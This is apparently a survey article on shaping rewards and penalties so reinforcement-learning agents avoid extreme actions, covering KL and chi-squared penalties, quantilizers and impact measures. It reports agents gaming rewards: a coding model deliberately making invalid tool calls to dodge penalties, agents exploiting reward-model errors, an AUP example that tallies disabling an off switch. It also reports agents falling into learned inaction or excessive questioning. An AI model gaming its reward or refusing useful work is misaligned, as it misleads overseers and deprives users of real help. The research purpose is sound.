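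Removing the incentive to fail does not teach an agent to stay away from the limit. Traue and colleagues trained ten agents on the shifted reward, and the agents exceeded the motor's limits about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. They suggest this may be because the agents kept quantities such as the current close to the maximum, where a little exploration noise was enough to exceed it.

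### When a violation also shrinks the penalties

The algorithm that Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues used for their lunar robot treats each broken limit as a partial ending of the episode. It converts the violation into a probability δ that the robot's rewards stop, then multiplies the reward at that step and all later rewards by 1 − δ. The value of δ is at most 25% for soft limits, such as those on joint speed, and 100% for hard limits, such as the one against falling over.

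Any penalties in the reward shrink too, which is why the team avoided them. If r⁺ is the task reward, ψ the penalised quantity and λ its coefficient, the reward at that step becomes

(1 − δ)r⁺ − (1 − δ)λψ.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for its task and loses 3 for using too much power, for a total of −2. Breaking a soft limit as badly as possible improves this to −1.5, and breaking a hard limit improves it to 0. Breaking a limit also shrinks later rewards, which is a further gain if they are expected to be negative too. The robot therefore has the same reason to break a limit as the other robot had to fall over.

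When the total is positive, breaking a limit still lowers it, but by less than the designer intended. With 3 points for the task and a penalty of 1, a violation at δ = 25% removes 0.75 points of task reward but also 0.25 points of the penalty, so the total falls by 0.5. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues argue that such cases are common, because a robot that exceeds its torque and joint speed limits usually also uses more power.

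With only positive rewards, this cannot happen. In place of a penalty on ψ, the robot earns

e^(−ψ/μ),

which is 1 when ψ is zero and falls towards 0 as ψ grows. For power, they set μ to half the nominal peak, so the robot keeps 37% of this reward at half the peak and 14% at the peak. Multiplying by 1 − δ can now only reduce the return.

One of their objections to penalties is that after a hard violation, where δ = 1, the robot has no reason to limit its power use because the penalty is multiplied by zero. The same objection applies to this version, because the positive reward is also multiplied by zero. However, zero is now the worst possible result, whereas under penalties it could be an improvement.

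With positive rewards, an agent can still learn to do nothing. A robot that stands still earns the full reward for smoothness and low power, so the task reward has to make moving worthwhile. The argument for positive rewards is algebraic, since the experiments removed constraints one at a time or together and did not compare the two kinds of reward. To keep the robot from becoming too cautious early on, the team gradually raised the maximum δ for soft limits from 5% to 25% over the first 60% of training.

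### Both escapes in a coding assistant

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports both kinds of escape in Composer, a coding model made by the software company Cursor. Cursor trains Composer on real users' responses to its work and can release an updated version as often as every five hours.

Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately, because this avoided a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. With a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt averages −0.6, so a discarded example, which counts as 0, is better. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples, which serves the same purpose as the final penalty for the motor.

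Composer fell into a subtler form of the inaction trap. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it did not write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. A blanket penalty on questions would have been the wrong fix, because asking a question is the right response to an ambiguous request.

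### Why group-relative training is prone to inaction

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, explain how group-relative training methods such as GRPO can lead language-model agents to stop acting or end the episode early. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for its group. Training makes attempts more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing. The same happens if every attempt succeeds, even if some deleted files. Adding a penalty makes the rewards differ again. The table shows four failed attempts to fix a bug, with a penalty of 0.4 for a destructive command, and omits the usual division by the standard deviation.

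| Attempt | Advantage, outcome only | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the right file | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Runs the tests | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Deletes a directory | 0 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |

The penalty correctly discourages the deletion, but it encourages doing nothing as strongly as useful work. On hard tasks, where nearly every group fails, the agent gets this signal repeatedly, with no successes to counter it. In one of Li and Shi's tests, a chain of file operations, the agent learned nothing from 65% of training rounds when it was trained on the outcome alone, because every attempt in those rounds failed.

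### Four rules for penalising an agent's actions

Li and Shi keep the reward for the outcome and add a second channel for individual actions. A program checks each action against fixed rules, such as "read a file before changing it" or "do not repeat a request that the user has just refused". The algorithm penalises the part of the text that produced the action if the action breaks a rule, and credits it if the action fulfils a requirement. The algorithm normalises the two channels separately before combining them, as Girgis and colleagues do with rewards and costs.

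They give four design rules:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. The surest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the reward for the outcome as the main reason to act. Never train on the penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, so that the agent has something to move towards.
4. Make sure that the agent can reach the compliant action early in training, and that it cannot satisfy the check in some unintended way.

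The fourth rule matters because a credit can only reinforce something the agent tries. Li and Shi built a task in which the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even with the rule in its instructions, so no credit applied and every method based only on rewards ended at zero. Adding one scripted demonstration led to perfect success on new cases.

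A language model acting as judge is a weaker check than a program. In a customer-service test with a small model, Li and Shi replaced the program with the model's own judgement of its actions. The judge caught every violation, but about 6% of the actions it flagged were not violations. Agents trained with the judge averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task, compared with 0.38 violations and a 33% success rate for agents trained with the program. The 33% figure is uncertain, because its standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs is what one completely successful run and two complete failures would give.

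### Fewer destructive commands on TerminalBench

Li and Shi's most realistic test of harm used TerminalBench, where an agent runs real shell commands in a container, an isolated software environment. The rules flagged destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory or dropping a database. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, five times with each kind of reward.

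| Average over five runs | Outcome reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |
| Share of tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The penalised agents kept acting. They took about three times as many productive actions as the other agents, and committed about one violation for every 20 productive actions, while the other agents committed almost one for each. The drop in violations is also large compared with the variation between runs.

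The agents succeed too rarely to show how much, if at all, this restraint lowers their success rate. The gap of 2.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 4 points, so the penalty may have had no effect or may have eliminated most of the agents' successes. Li and Shi describe the two rates as statistically equal and near the floor. They expect the benefit to persist in more capable models, because attempts will still differ in how many rules they break, but they leave this to future work.

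The result may not carry over unchanged to more capable agents. Li and Shi describe their rules as neutral, meaning that breaking them does not decide whether the agent completes the task. They also say that breaking such rules often raises the apparent success rate. A weak agent seldom gets far enough for a destructive shortcut to help, but a capable one might. If a shortcut raises the chance of earning 1 point from 60% to 80%, the agent still gains on average by taking it when the penalty is below 0.2 points.

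Li and Shi designed easier tasks in system administration and customer service. Agents trained only on the outcome learned to solve these tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. When training combined a penalty with credits and demonstrations, violations fell almost to zero and success stayed high, for models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. A penalty without the credits and demonstrations did not reliably produce both results. Agents can therefore follow the rules and still succeed when the task allows both, which Li and Shi could ensure when designing these tasks.

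In a software-repair test, agents fixed almost no bugs with or without the method, and the method did not increase the number fixed. Agents trained only on the outcome stayed at about 1.5 productive actions per episode, while two runs with the method rose to 6.5 and 11.4. Li and Shi acknowledge that part of this rise occurs because the credits directly reward running tests and making edits. The decline in penalised habits, such as repeating a failed command, is better evidence of improvement.

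### What happened with the penalty alone

The clearest collapse occurred when Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. They tested five training signals, three times each. Three of the signals had no penalty and credited valid steps or progress towards a proof, and with these the model kept working in every run. A signal that only penalised steps with errors reduced success to essentially zero in all three runs, because the easiest way to avoid errors was to attempt nothing.

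When a credit for progress was added to the penalty, one run reached perfect success, but the other two still collapsed. Li and Shi report only this pattern, not precise effects, because results varied so much between runs. None of the five signals combined the penalty with only the outcome reward, so the test supports the warning against using a penalty alone better than it supports the claim that an outcome reward is enough to prevent the trap. Penalising errors is also odd in theorem proving, where failed attempts are a normal part of finding a proof.

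A badly chosen rule can cause the same collapse in customer service. In simulated airline requests, success depended on details such as whether a passenger was entitled to a refund. Li and Shi applied generic rules about the order of steps, including a rule to confirm before making a call that changes a booking. Within a few rounds, the agent stopped making such calls. Rules drawn from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided the collapse when Li and Shi also phased them out early. On average, these rules still worked no better than training on the outcome alone, because they showed which changes were permitted but not which one the customer wanted.

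### Rewarding action as well as restraint

Several other training methods also try to discourage excessive caution. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent with a harmless request and a suitable tool has to call the tool without asking for confirmation. In riskier situations it has to ask the user, then act if the user agrees and refuse if not. An agent that always refuses or always asks therefore misses the reward on every harmless request.

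OpenAI rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex for leaving a simulated user's edits in place. By itself, this reward could encourage the model to do nothing, since that would also avoid reverting the user's edits. The reward needs to be paired with a coding task, so that the model has to make its own changes without destroying the user's. OpenAI also instructed the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user, and built a separate evaluation of destructive actions.

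*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a judge that sees every intermediate action, so it can mark down an agent that acted unsafely before reaching an acceptable answer. The judge's score ranges from 0 to 3, and a correct format adds up to 2 points. A penalty for long turns starts at 400 tokens (short pieces of text) and reaches 2 points at 1,200. A brief refusal avoids this penalty and can still earn the format points, so only the judge's score rewards the agent for helping. Li and Shi's results with a self-judging model suggest checking such scores carefully, although their judge was a much smaller part of a different design.

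Penalties on tool use raise the same problem in a milder form. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, note that trained agents call a calculator or search engine even for trivial questions, but that a uniform penalty on calls can also suppress the calls that hard questions need. Their method, EAPO, makes the penalty depend on difficulty. For each question it samples 16 attempts, at least two of them without tools, and defines the difficulty d as the share that are wrong. It then multiplies each attempt's reward by

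d + (1 − d)e^(−βk),

where k is the number of calls beyond the fewest that any correct attempt needed, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take β = 0.5 and a correct attempt with two extra calls. If 14 of the 16 attempts are right, it keeps 45% of its reward. If only two are right, it keeps 92%.

Multiplying rewards can cause the same problem the lunar robot had. EAPO gives a badly formatted attempt −1, and the formula shrinks that penalty too. On the easy question, a badly formatted attempt with two unnecessary calls receives −0.45, while one with no unnecessary calls receives the full −1. Applying the multiplier only to positive rewards would avoid this.

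With a 7-billion-parameter model, EAPO reduced the average number of calls on knowledge questions from 2.87 under ordinary group-relative training to 2.08, and raised the answer score from 46.8 to 51.6. On mathematics, calls hardly changed (0.96 and 0.99), while accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%. EAPO also changes how much each word of an attempt counts in training, so the penalty may not explain all of the gain. The main comparison leaves out OTC, the uniform penalty that the team criticises.

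### Restraint after the penalty stops

Li and Shi gradually remove the penalties and credits once the agent follows the rules, because keeping them in place made episodes longer and more elaborate than necessary. After that, the outcome reward encourages the agent to break any rule that makes success harder, and gives it no reason to keep following a neutral rule.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness, with the two scored separately, kept 84% of their safety gains after the second stage. This is somewhat reassuring, but the training used preferences between responses, not penalties on individual actions, so the figure may not apply to an agent that learned restraint from a rule-checking program. A designer who removes the penalty can keep running the program to count violations,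 with little overhead.

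## What if the extreme actions cannot be listed in advance?

A program can check an agent's actions only against rules that someone has written. A chatbot can produce more replies than anyone could list, and a household robot can cause damage its designer never imagined. The designer can instead choose a baseline and penalise departures from it. The baseline can be a way of behaving, such as how people normally write, or a state of the world, such as how a room would look if the robot had done nothing.

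### Distance from a reference policy

A reference policy is a policy that the designer takes as normal behaviour. For a chatbot, this is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The most common measure of distance from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)),

where π(a) is the probability of action a under the new policy and π₀(a) is its probability under the reference policy. The logarithm is large when the agent takes an action far more often than the reference policy does, and D averages it over the agent's own actions. The unit is the nat. Developers often train chatbots on the scores of a reward model, a network that has learned to predict human ratings. Most such training still used a KL penalty as of 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

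The agent maximises its expected reward minus βD, where β is the penalty coefficient. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy. Moving a little probability onto action a changes the total at a rate of R(a) − β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β, where R(a) is the reward. At the optimum this rate is the same for every action, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one action to another. Solving for π(a) gives

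π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × e^(R(a)/β).

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain kind of reply one time in a million, and that kind earns 13.8β more reward than any other. Since e^13.8 is about a million, the trained agent gives that kind of reply about half the time. To become as common, a reply that is normally one in a thousand would have to earn only 6.9β more, and one that is normally one in a billion would have to earn 20.7β more. The coefficient β therefore sets how unusual an action may be for a given gain in reward. The penalty rules out an action completely only if the reference policy never takes it.

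*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the same formula as an update of beliefs. The reference policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the trained policy combines the two. In this interpretation, the penalty helps define the goal, so a designer who trusts the reward less should give it less weight by raising β.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

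A reward model only approximates what people want, and it is least reliable on replies unlike those it learned from. The KL penalty is supposed to keep the agent away from such replies. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

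Their proof uses an agent that almost always copies the reference policy. With probability 10/t, it instead picks a reply whose score is too high by more than t. This adds at least about 10 points to its average score, whatever t is. The table gives the KL divergence for reference policies that produce such errors with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and e^(−t) (a light tail).

| Size of error, t | How often the agent exploits it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
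|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the agent can make the divergence arbitrarily small by exploiting larger errors less often, whereas the divergence stays near 10 nats with the light tail.

The general theorem assumes only that the reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite average under the reference policy. For any chosen reward level and any positive KL divergence, there is then a policy with a higher average reward and a smaller divergence from the reference policy. For language models, Kwa and colleagues also assume that each token simply extends the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true value of replies is light-tailed, these policies become no better than the reference policy as the divergence approaches zero, however high their reward. Kwa and colleagues call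 this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Raising β does not help, because the average of e^(R/β) under the reference policy is infinite for every β, so the formula for the best policy does not give a valid policy.

They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the designer can make the average true value as high as they like by lowering β. Kwa and colleagues think that independence fails in practice. Earlier experiments by other researchers found that pushing a reward model's score higher eventually makes replies worse, which should not happen with light-tailed, independent errors.

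Heavy tails do not seem to be the explanation, at least for the two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested. On 16,000 replies from a chatbot, the scores of one model, Starling 7B-alpha, were roughly normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. An agent that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chatbot but gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so rarer and larger errors may exist. A designer can prevent the problem by capping the reward, but a stock-trading agent would then have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

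### A stronger penalty on rare actions

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π(a)/π₀(a), while the chi-squared divergence (χ²) averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. An action the agent takes a million times as often as the reference policy counts as 13.8 in the KL average and a million in the χ² average. In the heavy-tailed example, χ² rises from about 10,000 at t = 100 to 10 million at t = 100,000, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

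Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied a family of measures, the Rényi divergences, that includes both. Order 1 is the KL divergence and order 2 is ln(1 + χ²). With a limit on χ², the best policy is proportional to

π₀(a) × max(0, R(a) − t),

for some threshold t. Its preference for an action grows in proportion to the reward above t, where the KL formula grows exponentially. Zhang and colleagues proved that a limit on any Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the average reward, provided that large rewards are no more common than e^(−(x/K)^θ) allows for some positive K and θ. This covers many heavy tails but not the 1/t³ tail in the table. For χ², a finite variance is enough, because the average reward can rise by at most the reward's standard deviation times √χ². These results limit how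 far the agent can inflate its score. They do not show that its replies get better.

Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model and used a stronger reward model to judge the results. The small model's scores looked light-tailed, so the team raised the magnitude of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 to create heavy tails. The stronger model's score rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Some of this difference may come from a heavier penalty, because all the runs used β = 1 and a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases.

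A second experiment left the scores unaltered and had the agent search for meaningless token sequences that a reward model rates highly. Under the KL penalty, the agent's score kept rising while a separate reward model's rating rose and then fell. With orders 2 and 4, the separate rating levelled off instead of falling. This is better evidence that heavy tails can arise without a researcher adding them, though the set-up was a deliberate attack and the reward model's input did not include the question being answered.

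### When the reference policy is an imitation

Designers want the agent to stay close to people they trust, but a chatbot's reference policy is only a model that predicts what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that an agent can exploit the difference between the model and the trusted people. Suppose those people would never take some action, but the model has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in a million. If the agent takes the action with any positive probability, its KL divergence from the people is infinite, but its divergence from the model remains finite however often it takes the action.

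Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For every explanation of how people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, and then predicts that people will pursue maximum reward. Past data fit both equally well, because the event has never occurred. If the second explanation's program is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it at least about one millionth of the weight of the first. After the event, the agent can then get near-maximal reward with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 13.9 nats, however long it continues to act.

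More data barely helps, because the bound depends on how complicated the event is to describe, and simple new events keep turning up. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, which they argue is likely when the reward is imperfect. The idealised imitator cannot be computed, so the theorem does not directly describe a real language model.

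They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the reference policy. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats per episode of 256 tokens. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because after those Mixtral also predicted more silence.

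With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore a student in even that share of real conversations. Another language model judged the original Mixtral teacher better than the trained one in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20. Silence was no less frequent in longer episodes with the same total budget, so the researchers recommend limiting the total divergence over an episode, not the average per token. The experiment shows that an agent can steer an imitator into simple, unusual behaviour, but it does not show that dangerous behaviour is simple.

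Changing the measure of distance does not necessarily help. Total variation distance measures how much probability two policies assign differently, regardless of how rare an action was to begin with. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent limited by this distance raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the reference policy perfectly copies the trusted people. With a limit of 5%, the agent can move 5% of its probability onto an action those people would never take.

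Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the trusted behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the true explanation is in the set, an agent that stays within a KL budget of this imitator also stays within the same budget of the trusted people. No one has a practical way to compute such an imitator for a large model, so they could not test it.

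### Distance between the states that policies reach

A KL penalty on actions can also miss small changes that add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated insulin pump whose reward overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore measures the distance between the policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action in it.

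Their theorem assumes that the reward used in training, the proxy, has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. It also assumes that the new policy never does anything the reference policy never does. If G is the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, the gain in true reward is at least

(G − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ,

with both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. Take ρ = 0.8 and G = 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the formula gives −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The theorem suggests subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward, and a smaller multiple when the correlation is stronger.

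Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a guarantee in general. In some tasks, the bound in their own guarantee never rises above zero, even though a policy exists that improves both rewards. The safest choice by this measure is then to keep the reference policy.

They tested the penalties on five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and glucose.

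| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL over actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² over states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the reference. In traffic, for example, the automated cars raised the average speed by blocking a motorway's entrance ramp. The χ² penalty did best on all five tasks. For glucose, most of the improvement came from comparing states, since a KL penalty over states and actions did almost as well (−48.9). For watering tomatoes, the choice of χ² mattered more, because the same KL penalty reached only 6.86. A chatbot that gives a single reply has no later states to compare, so the two kinds of distance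 are the same, and its small gain from χ² is within the variation between runs. For all these results, Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best coefficient for each penalty, which a designer who doesn't know the true reward cannot do.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculated the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation:

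ρG − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − G²).

In the example with χ² = 1, this guarantees a gain of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Training on this worst case gave better worst-case results than the original method. Liu and colleagues also found that the original method's policies still visited states the reference policy does not, which breaks an assumption of both theorems. The neural network that estimates the distance had trained too little to recognise unfamiliar states, and more training greatly reduced these visits. They add that there is no principled way to choose ρ when the true reward is unknown.

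### Improving the reward instead

Penalising distance does not correct errors in the reward. For this reason, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" and recommends improving the reward. It also cites two 2025 projects that trained language models to reason without a KL penalty. One of them used rewards from fixed rules instead of a learned model. Such rewards leave less room for the errors the penalty guards against, though an agent can still exploit a badly written rule.

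*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes another way to keep the agent where the reward model is accurate. The method penalises steep gradients during training, because reward models tended to be more accurate where the training objective was flat. It worked better than a KL penalty across a range of language-model tasks, including mathematics judged by another model. The agent can then move far from the reference policy, which helps if the reward is good there but is risky otherwise.

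### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces the problem with an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and does so whether or not this causes a crash. MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantilizer, which limits how much more often an agent may take any action than a reference policy would. It ranks actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's behaviour, such as the top 1%.

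The safety bound takes one step. Restricting the reference policy to its top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q, and no action gains more than that. If h(a) is the harm from action a, and harm is never negative, then

Σ π(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(a)h(a).

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the reference policy, even if the reward does not include the harm at all. When q = 1%, an action with a probability of one in a million under the reference policy has a probability of at most one in 10,000, however large its reward. Under a KL penalty, a large enough reward makes the same action almost certain.

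*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a version of the definition that also handles ties. If several actions at the edge of the top fraction have the same reward, they share the remaining probability in proportion to how often the reference policy takes them.

A chatbot can get a similar guarantee by drawing n replies from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest score. A reply can be chosen only if it is drawn, so its probability is at most n times its probability under the reference policy. With n = 100, the bound on harm is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1%. Zhang and colleagues proved that the average score also grows slowly with n for the tails they consider.

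The bound applies to one choice from one distribution. An agent that quantilizes each of 10 successive decisions at q = 10% could make some sequences of actions 10 billion times as likely as they are under the reference policy. To keep the factor at 10, the designer has to quantilize over whole plans, which requires a reference policy that produces whole plans worth choosing from.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the reference policy is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantilizer to someone who picks at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, but the comparison doesn't explain how to get a heap that can be trusted. If the reference policy is an imitation that gives a disastrous plan a probability of one in a million, a 1% quantilizer can raise this to one in 10,000, which may be too high.

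The other objection is that performance suffers, because a quantilizer can't reliably use a plan that is better than nearly everything the reference policy would do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects optimising less strongly to reduce performance significantly, since it restricts planning everywhere, and doesn't expect the approach to be worthwhile. The loss may be acceptable for a system that only has to match a skilled person.

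### Penalties on impact

A robot with no reference policy can still avoid changing the world more than its task requires. One way to measure this is to ask which states it can no longer reach. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state s from state x as

R(x; s) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves,

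where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to s. With γ = 1, this is the best possible chance of ever getting there. The penalty for being in state x, when the baseline state is b, is the average over all states s of

max(0, R(b; s) − R(x; s)).

Suppose a robot can stand in any of 25 places in a room with two vases, each intact or broken, giving 100 possible states. Breaking one vase makes 50 of them permanently unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking the second raises the penalty to 0.75. A cruder penalty that depends only on whether the robot can restore the original state would be 1 after the first vase and still 1 after the second, so it would give the robot no reason to spare the second vase.

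Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent could achieve instead of where it could go. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer chooses some auxiliary rewards, which the agent never has to pursue. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest return available under auxiliary reward i after action a, the penalty is proportional to the average of

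|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose the attainable return is 50 after doing nothing, 30 after breaking a tool and 80 after disabling the robot's own off switch. The penalties are 20 for the tool and 30 for the switch. Relative reachability would not penalise disabling the switch, because it counts only losses and a robot that nobody can turn off can reach more states. In small gridworlds, even randomly generated auxiliary rewards led to cautious but effective behaviour.

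### What to compare the world with

Both methods need a baseline, and a poor one can reward bad behaviour. The table gives three options.

| Baseline | What it compares with the present | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before the agent acted | The agent stops a person from eating dinner, because eating is irreversible |
| Inaction from the start | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase, then breaks it to match the baseline |
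| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent skipped only its latest action | Harm that earlier actions have already set in motion looks normal |

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and penalties in gridworlds built to expose such incentives. Combining a stepwise baseline with relative reachability avoided the problems they tested, while simpler baselines and the cruder irreversibility penalty did not. To catch delayed harm, a stepwise comparison must look ahead to each action's later effects. It also assumes that doing nothing is safe. In a car on a motorway, doing nothing means releasing the wheel and crashing, so steering normally would count as a large impact.

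Neither penalty distinguishes good effects from bad ones. If a medical robot permanently cures a patient's disease, the states in which the patient has that disease become unreachable, and relative reachability penalises this like any other loss. A designer can outweigh the penalty with a large enough reward for the intended effect, but then has to list the good effects instead of the bad ones. Penalties on distance from a reference policy have the same weakness, since an unusually good answer can be as improbable under that policy as a nonsensical one.

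### SafeLife

SafeLife is a game for testing side effects at a larger scale. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could use them in such large, changing environments. Counting reachable states, for example, is impractical when the grid has more possible patterns than a computer could list.

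*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) adapted attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. The earlier gridworlds had a few fixed layouts, with one immediate side effect in each. SafeLife generates its levels at random, offers many chances to do damage and lets the effects unfold over time. An agent with a single, randomly generated auxiliary reward completed its tasks with modest extra effort and avoided many side effects, though not all. This is encouraging because the designer did not have to specify which patterns mattered.

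The weight on the penalty still matters. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* trained SafeLife agents with a range of coefficients λ on side effects. In the first task, agents had to fill marked squares with living cells without disturbing existing patterns. The score was

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects.

An agent that earned 80% of the reward in 500 steps would have 72.5 points before side effects were deducted. Side effects above about 0.36 would bring its score below zero, which is the score for doing nothing. Every agent in the sweep scored below zero. Some earned a moderately high reward and others had few side effects, but no agent did both.

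The second task, removing patterns, was easier, and agents with small penalties scored well. The value of λ made little difference until it reached about 0.35. Performance then fell quickly, and side effects dropped to near zero only after the agents had largely given up the task. Between those points, the agents did worse on both performance and side effects. This is the inaction trap again, and no value of λ in the sweep made the agents both safe and effective.

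In the third task, agents had to reach an exit. Each level had a region of fragile green patterns, which usually collapsed or spread when an agent walked past, and a region of yellow patterns, which new random growth soon repaired. A careful agent would have walked through the yellow region. Larger penalties reduced the damage somewhat, but the agents did not reliably learn to take that route at any value of λ.
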